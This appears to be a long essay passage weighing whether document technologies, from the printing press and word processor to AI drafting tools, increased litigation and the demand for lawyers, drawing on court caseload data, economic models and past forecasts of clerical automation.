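A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than a thousand pages in discovery for every page they showed at trial. This suggests a lot of waste, although a page never shown at trial can still help to settle a case. No comparable figure exists from before digitisation, so the ratio does not show that the waste grew.

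Similarly, litigators told Karp (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases*, that AI finds useful details in large collections of documents far faster than junior lawyers or paralegals can, but does not speed up cases because lawyers still have to decide how to use what it finds.

### Where documents stayed short

Courts can limit the length of documents, as the federal appeals courts do with briefs. Penrose points out that judges have demanded shorter briefs from lawyers while still writing long opinions themselves. A cap keeps the two sides from competing to write the longer brief, but they can still file more motions. Arbel adds that a cap is hard on people with little money, because cutting a document takes time. AI models are good at summarising, so this burden may soon disappear, and lawyers will be able to fit more argument into the same number of words.

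Standard forms stay short even when their writers have the best machines. Coates compares his merger contracts with the licences software companies ask customers to accept. Those licences averaged 1,517 words in 2003 and 1,938 at the end of the study he cites, about a twentieth of the length of a merger agreement. They grew roughly 3.5 percent a year, against nearly 5 percent for merger contracts, but their language got no more complicated. A software company writes one licence for all its customers, and hardly any of them read it or negotiate. Privacy policies are also standard forms, yet Curl and colleagues report that they grew in much the same way as merger contracts. Negotiation with an opponent therefore can't be the only reason legal documents get longer.

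Some scholars argue that German contracts serve the parties as well as American ones do, in fewer words. German lawyers have the same word processors as American lawyers, so if these scholars are right, the difference must come from the legal system. Curl and colleagues suggest that long contracts may be necessary only where the risk of a lawsuit is as high as it is in America. This comparison supports the institutions view, but it rests on the scholars' judgement of results that are hard to measure.

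Lawyers also sometimes cut text. In Coates's examples of the clause that names a court for disputes, the 2007 version is twice as long as the basic 2012 version. By 2012, though, many contracts also had to name a second court for disputes about financing, so the full arrangement was longer than before.

### AI and the number of lawsuits

Researchers have measured the number of documents more carefully for AI than for any earlier machine. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. They focused on people who sue or defend themselves without a lawyer, who have the most to gain from a free tool that can draft a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

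| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

In 2025 there were 79 percent more of these cases than the earlier average. Civil cases as a whole rose about 14 percent, and these cases accounted for 59 percent of that increase. Shah and Levy describe the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers as flat, although their totals imply that it was about 7 percent above the earlier average.

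Several details fit the idea that AI caused the rise. Nearly all of it came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where most of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. It was also widespread, with all but six states having more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

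Shah and Levy also ran a program that detects AI-written text on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5 percent of those from 2025 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Few complaints from self-represented people are available, so the sample contains mostly lawyers' complaints. It is therefore better evidence that AI use is growing in the courts than that AI caused the extra cases.

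Each case also generated more docket entries. By the spring of 2025, the docket (the court's running list of filings and orders) of a typical self-represented case had 23.3 entries after 180 days, up from 16.9. Where both sides had lawyers, the number rose from 18.2 to 22.5. This looks like the arms race that Curl and colleagues describe, but an entry may be a one-line order or a fifty-page motion, so the counts do not measure length. The extra entries have not slowed the courts so far. About the same share of self-represented cases finished within 180 days as before the pandemic, and the plaintiffs did about as well as before, rarely winning.

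Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignore other causes of self-representation, such as the economy, and rely on suspect detection software. The objection about the economy is weak, because the self-represented share stayed near 11 percent even through the Great Recession. The software is also less of a concern, because it wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints and the count of cases doesn't depend on it. Georgetown Law is right that the study can't prove cause, though, and Shah and Levy say so too. Everybody got access to the same AI models at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Still, a rise this large after two decades of stability, in the kinds of case where drafting help matters most, would be hard to explain without AI.

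This is the clearest support so far for the first step of the expansion view, since cheaper drafting seems to have brought in people who would not otherwise have sued. But most of these extra plaintiffs drafted their complaints without a lawyer, so their cases create work mainly for lawyers defending the companies and government agencies they sue.

### Whether litigation will double

Arbel's essay is more cautious than the forecast of a two- to fivefold rise that Curl and colleagues take from it. The figures come from a passage about court budgets, where he asks how much money the courts would need if there were room for an increase of that size. He adds that most of this potential will never turn into lawsuits. His own forecast is that a doubling is "not implausible". He says readers should reject his main claim if AI has had no noticeable effect on litigation within five to eight years,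 between 2030 and 2033.

Arbel starts from the number of disputes that never reach a court. One study he cites estimates that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. Some people cannot afford a lawyer, and others never realise they have a claim. Arbel asked ChatGPT about a landlord who wanted a tenant to pay for removing mould from a basement, and it replied that this was normally the landlord's responsibility. A lawyer would already know this, but the tenant would learn that somebody else was at fault and might owe her something.

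Federal figures are moving toward meeting his test but are still far from a doubling. Self-represented cases grew by 32 percent between 2024 and 2025. If they kept growing at that rate and all other cases stayed level, total federal civil cases would reach twice their old average around 2031. Few trends continue that steadily, and people with the easiest claims to file may already have filed them. State and local courts, however, handle over 90 percent of American civil cases, with simpler rules and usually lower fees. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there but have not yet measured it.

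Courts can also bring the number of lawsuits back down. Arbel compares judges to thermostats because they tend to tighten the rules when too many cases arrive. In decisions in 2007 and 2009, for example, the US Supreme Court began to require complaints to show that a claim was plausible, partly because the old standard exposed defendants to expensive discovery. According to a study he cites, the change had little effect on filing except among people without lawyers. AI weakens this kind of filter because it can turn a vague grievance into a polished complaint, and Arbel expects courts to respond with higher fees or stricter standards. These measures would probably first keep out the people who have filed most of the additional lawsuits since 2023.

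## Whether cheaper documents raised the demand for lawyers

In the 1970s the number of American lawyers rose by 76 percent, from 326,000 to 574,000. Moini credits the word processor, which let firms draft faster and take on more work per lawyer. The example looks strong because the profession grew by nearly 6 percent a year in that decade, compared with about 1.5 percent a year over the previous seventy years.

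The dates fit badly, though. Moini dates the first word processing program to 1976. If the profession grew at a steady rate through the decade, it had about 458,000 members by then, so just over half of the increase came before the program existed. Typewriters that stored text were on sale earlier, but most law firm secretaries probably did not have word processors until the mid-1980s.

The time it takes to train a lawyer widens the gap. An American law degree takes three years, so nearly everyone who joined the profession by 1979 had started law school by 1976. *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation* (Reshef and Slattery, 2024) reports that average enrolment at law schools rose from 125 in 1954 to 250 in 1972, then levelled off. By 1970 about three people took the admission test for every student who enrolled. Word processors may have helped firms keep the new lawyers busy, but most of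 those lawyers had chosen their career before the machines were common.

### Lawyers as a share of all workers

Moini gives the same kind of explanation for the next twenty years, when she credits computerised legal research. Her counts do rise in every period:

| Year | Lawyers | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 114,000 | |
| 1970 | 326,000 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 574,000 | 5.8% |
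| 2000 | Over 1,000,000 | About 3% |
| 2026 | 1,370,000 | About 1% |

Lawyers' share of employment is a better test of the expansion view than their number. Some new office machine was spreading in each of these periods, so any increase in the number of lawyers will seem to support that view. But the number of lawyers grew about as much as the American workforce, which roughly tripled between 1900 and 1970.

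Reshef and Slattery (2026) track the share of private employment in legal services, the industry made up of lawyers and their staff, from 1850 to 2015. The share was fairly stable for the first 120 years. Between 1970 and 1990 it more than doubled, from 0.53 to 1.15 percent, and lawyers' pay relative to other workers' rose by 60 percent. The share then held steady again. *Six Score Years and Ten*, which traces the profession through the census from 1850 to 1980, mentions the "staggering growth" of lawyer numbers in the decade and a half before its publication.

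The 2024 version breaks the changes down by period. The table lists them, in percentage points of all employment, beside the machine that was spreading through law offices at the time.

| Period | Machine | Legal services | Lawyers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1910 | Typewriter | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 1910–1930 | No major new one | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 1930–1950 | No major new one | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 1950–1970 | Photocopier | +0.11 | +0.03 |
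| 1970–1990 | Word processor | +0.58 | +0.24 |
| 1990–2010 | Personal computer on lawyers' desks | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Legal services' share of private employment was only roughly stable in the early years. It rose by a third, from 0.38 percent in 1920 to 0.51 percent in 1940. Reshef and Slattery attribute this to the financial boom of the 1920s and to law offices cutting fewer workers than other employers in the Depression. The rise after 1970 was nearly five times as large.

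### Why demand jumped after 1970

Reshef and Slattery attribute the jump to changes in the law. From the mid-1960s Congress passed major acts on civil rights, the environment, workplace safety and consumer protection, and then removed many controls on prices and entry in industries such as airlines and banking. They think these changes raised the demand for lawyers in three ways.

New laws widened the law's scope, the range of conduct that people can sue over. Before Congress banned discrimination in hiring, for example, a rejected applicant usually had no case. In their July 2026 slides, Reshef and Slattery measure scope by the pages of federal regulations per person, which rose by 160 percent between 1970 and 1990. Harvard Law School adapted by increasing courses on government and regulation from 20 to 35 percent of its catalogue.

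Many of the laws were also vague, which left judges to decide what they required. Deregulation could also leave more for judges to decide. Airlines once had to file their fares with a federal board, so there was little doubt about which prices were legal. After 1978 they set their own terms, and in 1995 the Supreme Court heard a claim that American Airlines had broken its contracts with customers. Reshef and Slattery measure this uncertainty by the share of federal laws that Congress amends within ten years, on the theory that legislators go back to repair unclear laws. This measure is rough, since legislators also amend clear laws that they have come to dislike.

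Finally, Congress let many winning plaintiffs collect their legal fees from the defendant, a rule called fee-shifting, as an alternative to hiring more officials to enforce the new laws. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. The number of federal statutes with a fee-shifting rule rose from 58 in 1970 to 184 in 1990. One of them, from 1976, covers civil rights cases, and its opponents in Congress called it a bonanza for lawyers.

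#### A model of what each side spends

To work out what these changes should do, Reshef and Slattery adapt a model of a lawsuit by the economists Hirshleifer and Osborne. Every dispute has a merit Y between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the defendant is clearly at fault and 0 that he clearly isn't. The plaintiff puts in legal effort Lp and the defendant Ld. If π is the plaintiff's chance of winning, her odds are

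π / (1 − π) = (Lp / Ld)^α × Y / (1 − Y)

where α is how much effort affects the result. Suppose the case is worth J dollars, each unit of effort costs γ dollars, and each side pays its own lawyers. If both sides choose their effort at the same time, each will choose

L = α × (J / γ) × Y(1 − Y)

The last part, Y(1 − Y), is largest when Y is one half, so the sides spend most when the law gives no clear answer. In a case worth $1 million with α at 0.5, each side spends $45,000 if the plaintiff is very likely in the right (Y = 0.9) and $125,000 if the case could go either way (Y = 0.5). In Reshef and Slattery's simulations, bunching disputes around the middle raises spending per case by 29 percent and total spending by two-thirds.

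Wider scope should therefore bring more cases without changing the spending on each one, while uncertainty should raise spending per case and so lawyers' pay. Fee-shifting should raise both the number of cases and the spending on each, because a plaintiff who expects to win also expects the defendant to pay the legal fees. Companies also have more reason to pay lawyers for clear contracts and careful procedures, which weaken any later claim against them.

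In this model, if an office machine halves the cost of legal effort, both sides buy twice as much of it and spend the same as before, because γ cancels out of each side's total spending, γ times L. This is the arms race that Curl and colleagues describe, with an elasticity of 1. A machine can raise the demand for lawyers in this model only by making it cheaper to start a case, which would bring in people who would not otherwise have sued.

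#### What the evidence shows

Reshef and Slattery tested these predictions with data going back to 1914. They compared the change in each measure of the law with the change in lawyers' share and pay five years later. A value of 0.5 in the table means that a change of one standard deviation in the first column's measure was followed by a change of half a standard deviation in lawyers' share or pay.

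| What changed five years earlier | Lawyers' employment share | Lawyers' relative pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of regulations per person | 0.40 | 0.12 (may be chance) |
| Share of laws later amended | 0.28 (may be chance) | 0.65 |
| Fee-shifting statutes per person | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The pattern matches the model well. More regulation came before more lawyers but not higher pay, amendments came mostly before higher pay, and fee-shifting came before both. But almost all the movement in these figures comes from one episode, so anything else that rose steeply between 1970 and 1990, including sales of word processors, could look like a cause.

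Individual laws give better evidence. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 let more workers sue over discrimination and increased what they could win. Within five years such suits in federal court had nearly doubled, adding about 15,000 a year, or 6 percent of all federal cases. Trademark suits also doubled after Congress allowed fee-shifting in them in 1975, though this added only about 1,000 a year. In both studies Reshef and Slattery compared the affected type of lawsuit with other types over the same years, so a machine that every lawyer could buy would not explain the increases. But the 1991 act came after the great expansion was over, and legal services' share barely moved despite the extra suits. The act shows that laws can create legal work, but not how much of the earlier growth they created.

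Lawyers' share of employment grew more in states where more workers were Black, and so more people could use the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It also grew more in states with more factories in polluted counties, which the Clean Air Act of 1970 affected most. State laws raised the share of lawyers in the specialties they concerned. When a state made manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of carelessness, the share of its lawyers specialising in negligence rose by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average share of 4.5 percent. Allowing one spouse to divorce without the other's consent raised the share in family law by about 0.5 points, compared with an average of 1.8 percent. Growth was largest in Washington, D.C., where much of this federal law is made. Legal services there rose from 0.8 to 4.2 percent of employment in twenty years, nearly all of it in private practice.

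#### The 13 percent estimate

Reshef and Slattery calculate that uncertain laws account for about 13 percent of the rise in demand, at a cost of some $23 billion in 2024. That figure covers only uncertainty, not the law's whole effect. They wanted to know how much of the extra spending was wasteful, so they treated the growth in the law's scope as worthwhile and estimated what uncertainty added to it. They do not give similar percentages for scope or fee-shifting.

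The estimate depends heavily on separating the effect of amended laws from that of pages of regulations, since the two increased together. When they account for the pages, each extra amended law per hundred is associated with a rise of 0.0011 points in lawyers' share of employment. When they leave the pages out, the figure is 0.0057, about five times as high, which would put uncertainty's part nearer two-thirds. Their earlier estimates of waste were much larger. The 2024 version counted 42 percent of legal pay as excessive, and *Legislation, Regulation, and Litigation* (Slattery and Reshef 2025), a summary for a policy journal, put waste at 40 percent of spending on legal services. The 2024 calculation treated all of the rise in relative pay since 1970 as excess, whatever had caused it. The new one is more careful, but its exact number does not deserve much weight.

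Other economists have explained the boom differently. In 1989, Sander and Williams argued that the supply of lawyers had grown faster than demand, and they doubted that social regulation mattered much, because the growth in lawyers' income came increasingly from companies. Reshef and Slattery reply that companies were paying to defend themselves against the suits that the new laws allowed. Some of the growth also came from the expansion of industries that use many lawyers, which, according to the slides, accounted for 23 percent of the rise in legal services' share of national output.

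### Ruling out the word processor

The slides briefly dismiss the idea that technology drove the boom, describing lawyers' share as "flat, then jump, then plateau". Office technology improved throughout, so it should not have produced a sudden rise that stopped in 1990, just as computers were reaching most lawyers' desks.

In the 2024 version, which has the fuller argument, Reshef and Slattery used government figures on the equipment each industry owns to compare law offices' computing and communications equipment with that of the rest of the private sector. Law offices were about as well equipped as other businesses until 1995, when they began to pull ahead. Reshef and Slattery argue that if computers had caused the boom, law offices would have been investing unusually heavily in them before 1990.

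The equipment figures show that lawyers were not ahead of everyone else in buying machines, but the machines may still have made a difference to them. The measure is relative, so it would stay flat if law offices and banks were both buying word processors at the same rate. A law firm may also gain more than a factory from the same machine, because documents are most of what it makes.

Comparisons between kinds of law are more convincing. Between 1972 and 1992 the share of American lawyers specialising in negligence rose from 7.1 to 13.4 percent, and the share in insurance nearly tripled, while the share in wills fell from 4.8 to 3.3 percent. Wills are full of standard paragraphs, so lawyers who write them have more to gain from stored text than lawyers who handle car accidents. The number of civil lawsuits per person rose sharply between 1970 and 1990 and the number of criminal cases did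 not, though lawyers in both kinds of case could use the same machines.

*The impact of common law on the volume of legal services*, an international comparison, finds that heavy use of lawyers is typical not just of America but of common-law countries in general, whose legal systems descend from England's. It attributes most of this to how easy it is to make contracts and go to court there. Richer countries and those more open to trade also use more lawyers. Because office machines are for sale everywhere, the comparison supports the institutions view of why countries differ, but it doesn't explain why America's legal work doubled when it did.

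### The price test

If people buy more of something because it has become cheaper to produce, its price should fall, whereas an increase in demand should raise both price and quantity. Between 1970 and 1990 the quantity of legal work and lawyers' relative pay both rose, so Reshef and Slattery conclude that demand grew faster than the supply of lawyers.

The measures all show a large pay rise, but its size varies. The slides' diagram shows lawyers' pay rising from 2.63 to 3.85 times the average wage, an increase of 46 percent rather than 60. The 2024 version shows partners' relative income rising by 30 to 50 percent.

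The same test can identify a drop in demand, which should reduce employment and weaken prices. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies struggled to borrow and gave more of their legal work to their own staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that law firms cut jobs and that growth in their prices slowed sharply.

#### A machine can make lawyers more valuable

Lawyers' pay is a seriously flawed measure of price. It is the price of an hour of a lawyer's work, but a labour-saving machine lowers the price of a contract, and the two prices can move in opposite directions.

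In the earlier example, a town buys 1,000 contracts a year at 10 hours each. If a lawyer's hour costs $50, each contract costs $500. Suppose a word processor halves the time per contract to 5 hours. If the elasticity is 1.5 and pay stays at $50, the price falls to $250, and the town wants about 2,830 contracts, or 14,100 hours. But new lawyers take years to train, so suppose only 12,000 hours are available. Clients then compete for those hours until pay reaches about $56, and the town buys 2,400 contracts at $279 each. The word processor alone has raised lawyers' total hours by 20 percent from the original 10,000 and their hourly pay by 12 percent.

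The expansion view can therefore pass a test based on pay. A better test would follow the price of the same will or lease over several decades, but Reshef and Slattery don't have such a series. Even with one, it would be hard to know whether a longer contract was a better product or just a more expensive one. In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz (2026) warns that legal productivity is hard to measure, and that writers who think law has become more expensive have missed evidence on both sides.

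The timing of the pay rise also gives the objection some support. Relative pay for employees in legal services rose most steeply in the 1980s, from 1.1 to 1.82 times the average elsewhere, when law firms were adopting word processors. Most of the gain went to lawyers, although secretaries did most of the typing. Pay for other law office staff rose from 0.78 times the average in 1980 to about the average in 1990, still slightly below its 1950 level.

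The objection doesn't easily explain why growth stopped. Lawyers got their own computers around 1990, and then electronic research, email and software for searching documents. If cheaper documents had doubled the profession's share in twenty years, these much better tools should have raised it further. Those who think word processors caused the boom could answer that clients had all the legal help they wanted by 1990. But that would be a problem for the expansion view of AI, which depends on millions of people still wanting legal help they can't afford.

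### Lawyers and lawsuits in the age of printing

An earlier boom in English legal work coincided with a new machine for producing documents, the printing press. Brooks (2008), in *Magna Carta in 16th Century English Legal Thought*, writes that lawsuits in the royal courts rose sharply from about 1560. By 1600 there were about four times as many per person as there are today. The small group of lawyers attached to those courts grew until it was about as large, relative to the population, as the legal profession was in the early twentieth century.

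Ross gives Brooks's estimates for the two main royal courts, King's Bench and Common Pleas. They had 2,100 cases at an advanced stage in 1490, 5,278 in the early 1560s, 23,147 in 1606 and 28,734 in 1640. The population roughly doubled over this period, from about 2.4 million to 5 million, so the number of cases per person grew six- to sevenfold.

Some people at the time blamed printing for the lawsuits. William Barlee, who favoured printing the law, reported that an old lawyer had told him that many lawsuits arose because printers had published the statutes in English for ordinary people. The lawyer William Hudson complained that the multitude would use law books to find "shifts to cloak their wickedness". Others, such as John Hales, who wanted the laws set out plainly, thought that people who understood the laws would sue each other less. Ross thinks that printing may have been one cause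 of the lawsuits, but also that it was easy to blame because nobody understood the real reasons well.

His own count of law books allows a rough check. He listed printings of books that a reader without legal training could understand, leaving out statutes, manuals for local officials and four old titles that printers kept reissuing.

| Years | Printings of general law books |
|---|---|
| 1501–1520 | 0 |
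| 1521–1540 | 2 |
| 1541–1560 | 3 |
| 1561–1580 | 23 |
| 1581–1600 | 16 |
| 1601–1620 | 36 |
| 1621–1640 | 42 |

The jump in the 1560s and 1570s does coincide with the start of the boom, but after that the two did not move together. Lawsuits more than quadrupled between the early 1560s and 1606, although fewer of these books appeared in the 1580s and 1590s than in the twenty years before. The number of printings then more than doubled, but lawsuits grew by only a quarter between 1606 and 1640, little faster than the population. The books were also scarce. The rules of the printers' company allowed at most 1,500 copies of a printing, so the 42 printings after 1620 could have produced no more than 63,000 books for 5 million people. Ross stresses that his count is rough, and a single book could have reached many people through a lawyer or a literate neighbour.

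Brooks attributes the boom more to trade, inflation and the decline of local courts. A growing population traded more, which led to more disputes, while the local courts that had once settled most small disputes were in decline. The royal courts would hear a claim only if it was worth at least 40 shillings, and prices rose sevenfold in the sixteenth century. Goods that cost 6 shillings in 1500 would have cost 42 by the end of the century, so an unpaid bill for them could then go to the royal courts. Some of the boom therefore came from cases moving out of local courts, and the total number of lawsuits in England probably rose less than the royal courts' caseload did.

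Sugarman reports in *Law, Law-Consciousness and Lawyers as Constitutive of Early Modern England* that many of the new cases were about debts and broken agreements, and that Brooks found the royal courts surprisingly cheap to use. Up to 70 or 80 percent of the people in them were neither very rich nor very poor. The historian Wilfrid Prest has pointed out problems with the statistics and with Brooks's conclusions from them, but only very large errors could erase a rise in cases of this size.

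The boom did not last. Brooks found more lawsuits per person under Elizabeth I and the early Stuarts than in the early nineteenth century, when printed books and forms were far more common. Lawyers began to rely on printed books only in about the 1620s, after the boom's fastest growth had ended. Printing may have helped to spread the habit of going to law, but it did not start the boom on its own or keep it going. It also left much of the cost of a lawsuit unchanged, because clerks still wrote out the papers in each case by hand.

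### The decades when lawyers' share stayed flat

Outside 1970 to 1990, lawyers multiplied in America without becoming more common. There were nearly three times as many in 1970 as in 1900, but there were also about three times as many workers. The extra 212,000 lawyers need no special explanation from typewriters or photocopiers, since an economy that triples in size will have more sales, leases, divorces and debts. (Between 1970 and today the workforce only doubled, while the number of lawyers quadrupled.)

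A machine could have had an effect even if the share stayed flat. It could have saved a lot of work that clients then replaced by asking for more, as happens when the elasticity is 1. Rising incomes or new laws could also have hidden a loss of jobs. Other industries were buying labour-saving machines too, so a flat share means only that law needed about as many workers as before relative to the rest of the economy.

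As typewriters spread, lawyers' share of the workforce fell by about a tenth of a percentage point between 1880 and 1910, which was probably around a quarter of its earlier level. The number of lawyers had nearly tripled between 1870 and 1900, so most of the fall probably came after 1900, when law firms were hiring typists. Reshef and Slattery think that the typewriter, the telephone and better filing let office staff take over tasks that lawyers had done themselves. On this account, the typewriter somewhat reduced the need for lawyers while creating jobs for office staff.

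Legal services' share of private employment has moved so little since 1990 that personal computers are unlikely to have greatly expanded or shrunk the market for lawyers. If computers cut the labour needed for a given amount of legal work by 15 percent, the employment formula implies that the share would have gone from 1.15 percent to 1.06 percent with a demand elasticity of 0.5, or to 1.24 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. It has averaged about 1.2 percent since then, which is consistent with a small gain, no effect, or a small loss that something else offset.

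The record shows no clear rise or fall in the demand for lawyers because of document machines. The word processor is the one possible exception, since it spread during the boom and probably helped lawyers keep up with the paperwork that new laws created. But changes in the law explain when, where and in which fields that growth occurred better than the word processor does.

The machines had a much clearer effect on the people who worked for lawyers. The number of other workers for every 100 lawyers in legal services can be worked out from Reshef and Slattery's shares:

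| Year | Other workers per 100 lawyers |
|---|---|
| Before 1900 | Under 5 |
| 1910 | 39 |
| 1970 | 89 |
| 1990 | 117 |
| 2002 | 144 |
| 2015 | 108 |

The figure for before 1900 looks too low, since Melville's fictional lawyer kept three copyists. Census takers probably recorded many copyists only as clerks, without noting that they worked for a lawyer. If so, legal work's total share of jobs before 1900 was higher than the records show, and the typewriter may have reduced it. The later figures are more reliable. Law offices added staff faster than lawyers while secretaries operated the word processors, and the ratio of staff to lawyers peaked only after lawyers had been typing for themselves for about a decade. It then fell by a quarter in thirteen years, although lawyers' share of all jobs hardly changed.

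## How earlier forecasts of office automation turned out

In the 1980s, economists argued about word processors and office computers much as they argue about AI now. Some thought the machines would remove most of the typing and filing, while others thought offices would grow enough to keep clerks busy. The years they were forecasting have passed, so we can now check who was right.

The best record of these forecasts is *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986). It compares the main ones and was prepared by two economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for a National Academy of Sciences panel on women's employment.

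Clerical workers grew from just under a tenth of American workers in 1940 to a fifth in 1980. In the 1960s, when companies were installing large central computers, some people predicted heavy losses of clerical jobs, but these did not happen. After 1980 the clerical share stopped rising, and in 1982 the number of clerical workers fell for the first time in 25 years. By then nearly a quarter of secretaries could use a word processor at work. But 1982 was the bottom of the deepest recession since the 1930s, so nobody could tell how much of the fall came from automation.

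(These figures use a wide definition of clerical work. It takes in bank tellers, postal clerks, teachers' aides and cashiers as well as secretaries, so the share is much higher than in Deming's figures for office support jobs.)

### Four forecasts from the early 1980s

**The Bureau of Labor Statistics.** The federal agency that counts American jobs first forecast how many people each industry would employ, and then what share of them would work in each occupation. The forecast for an occupation is the sum over all industries:

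jobs in the occupation = Σ (workers in industry k × the occupation's share of them)

An industry with a million workers, 2 percent of them typists, employs 20,000 typists. If the industry grows by a fifth, it will employ 21,600 typists if their share falls to 1.8 percent, but 12,000 if it falls to 1 percent. The bureau's analysts accounted for the effect of office machines mainly by adjusting these shares, and they relied on judgement to do it.

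The analysts did not publish their reasons for changing the shares, but Hunt and Hunt worked out the size of each change. The analysts expected economic growth between 1982 and 1995 to add 28 percent to the number of typists, and changes in typists' share of jobs in each industry to take away 12.5 percent. That left a gain of about 16 percent, from 975,000 to 1,129,000.

Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University used a model that traces what each industry buys from the others. They took the bureau's forecast of what people would buy and estimated how much labour computers would save in producing it. They assumed that a word processor would save 80 percent of typing time, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. Together, these assumptions cut the labour needed for a given amount of typing by 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7). They counted 24 percent of secretaries as full-time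 typists and assumed the rest typed for a fifth of their time. Typing therefore took 39 percent of secretaries' total hours, and word processors alone would save 22 percent of the total.

In their model, only computers could raise productivity, so employment in jobs that computers barely affected had to grow as fast as output. It therefore projected an implausible 46 percent increase in the number of US farm workers by 1995.

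Matthew Drennan forecast clerical jobs in six office industries, including banking, insurance and business services. He assumed that each industry would return to its 1970s growth rate after the recession, and that the mix of jobs would keep changing as it had from 1970 to 1978. His main forecast made no separate assumption about new machines, because the trend already included their effects so far. He called the resulting slowdown in clerical growth "firmly based" and "difficult to contest". He also made a second forecast, in case new office systems spread faster than the trend implied. It added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which cut the forecast growth in clerical jobs from 34 to 25 percent.

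David Roessner's team at Georgia Tech looked further ahead, to 2000, but only at banking and insurance. They polled eight experts from each industry, divided clerical jobs into six functions, such as input and communications, and estimated how much time technology would save in each. They expected voice recognition and optical scanning to replace most keying in the 1990s, and AI to produce "self-generating" software by 1998. They projected the amount of work forward in a straight line, without accounting for changes in its cost.

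| Forecaster | Jobs covered | Period | All clerical jobs | Secretaries and typists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Whole economy | 1982–1995 | +26% | +23% |
| Leontief and Duchin | Whole economy | 1982–1995 | −1% | −7% |
| Drennan | Six office industries | 1978–1990 | +34% | No separate forecast |
| Roessner | Banking | 1980–2000 | −25% | −16% |
| Roessner | Insurance | 1980–2000 | −39% | −34% |

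Hunt and Hunt thought Leontief, Duchin and Roessner were far too pessimistic, and forecast instead that clerical jobs would grow about as fast as the average for all jobs, or slightly slower, and that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase".

### What had happened by 1995

The bureau changed its job categories after 1982 and moved cashiers from clerical work to sales, so the fairest test is the change in the clerical share between 1984 and 1995 with cashiers added back. That period covers eleven of the thirteen forecast years. The first row of the table shows what would have happened if the clerical share had kept rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, as it did from 1940 to 1980.

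| Forecast or outcome | Period | Change in clerical share of all jobs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 1940–1980 continued | 1982–1995 | +3.3 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1982–1995 | −0.2 |
| Leontief and Duchin | 1982–1995 | −4.4 |
| Actual | 1984–1995 | +0.3 |

Extending forty years of steady growth gave a forecast 3 points too high, and Leontief and Duchin's model of automation gave one nearly 5 points too low. The bureau's analysts, who assumed that not much would change, came very close. Their next forecast was slightly worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1985) expected the spread of computerised office equipment to cut the clerical share, which no longer included cashiers, from 17.5 percent in 1984 to 16.7 percent in 1995. On the bureau's later figures, the share fell by only about 0.2 points.

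Hunt and Hunt's own forecast was also fairly accurate. Clerical jobs, excluding cashiers, grew by 20.5 percent over those eleven years, while all jobs grew by 21.8 percent. The number of secretaries rose by 12 percent.

The forecasts rank differently for secretaries, stenographers and typists alone. The bureau counted 4.14 million of them in 1984 and 4.17 million in 1995, almost no change. Its analysts had forecast a rise of 23 percent from 1982, and continuing the group's growth since 1970 would have given a rise of nearly 30 percent. Leontief and Duchin's forecast of a 7 percent fall was the closest, unless the group grew by more than 7 percent between 1982 and 1984, which these counts don't cover. Although they were badly wrong about clerical work as a whole, they were nearly right about these workers, whose main machine had changed.

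The group's total stayed steady, but offices gained 353,000 secretaries and lost 260,000 typists and 67,000 stenographers. Secretaries, unlike typists, had other work to do when the typing went away.

Drennan's forecast is harder to score because the government changed its categories in the early 1980s, leaving no clean 1990 count to compare with his. Clerical jobs in his six industries grew by 33 percent between 1970 and 1978. At that rate they would have grown another 53 percent by 1990, so his forecast of 34 percent already assumed considerable slowing. In the country as a whole, clerical jobs did grow more slowly than other jobs, as he expected, but the gap was much smaller than the one he forecast for his industries.

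### The typists who took ten years longer to go

The bureau's analysts forecast the number of typists three times, and each forecast was too high. They forecast 1,129,000 typists in 1995 from 1982 figures, and 954,000 from 1984 figures. The actual number in 1995 was 662,000. From 1988 figures, they forecast a small decline from 985,000 to 924,000 in 2000, but the actual number that year was 482,000.

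According to *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997), it seemed clear in 1984 that word processing would reduce the need for typists, but BLS analysts underestimated by how much. They thought that a great many offices already had word processors, so they did not expect the decline to speed up. Computers on the desks of the people who wrote the documents later made typists unnecessary.

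Leontief and Duchin's assumptions about typists look better now than they did in 1986. Typists' share of American jobs fell from 0.86 percent in 1984 to 0.51 percent in 1995 and 0.34 percent in 2000, a drop of 41 percent in the first eleven years and 61 percent over the whole period. The 56 percent saving that the two economists expected by 1990 took until about 1999. It came largely from authors doing their own typing, which the economists had left out of their calculation. They had assumed that typists would type five times as fast.

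### Lawyers, paralegals and legal secretaries in 2000

The bureau's forecasts for 1988 to 2000 are the most useful for law because they list legal jobs separately. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) compared them with the outcomes. The table's second column shows a cruder forecast that extends each job's 1984–1988 growth through 2000.

| Job | 1988 | 2000 if the 1984–88 growth had continued | Bureau's forecast for 2000 | Actual in 2000 |
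|---|---|---|---|---|
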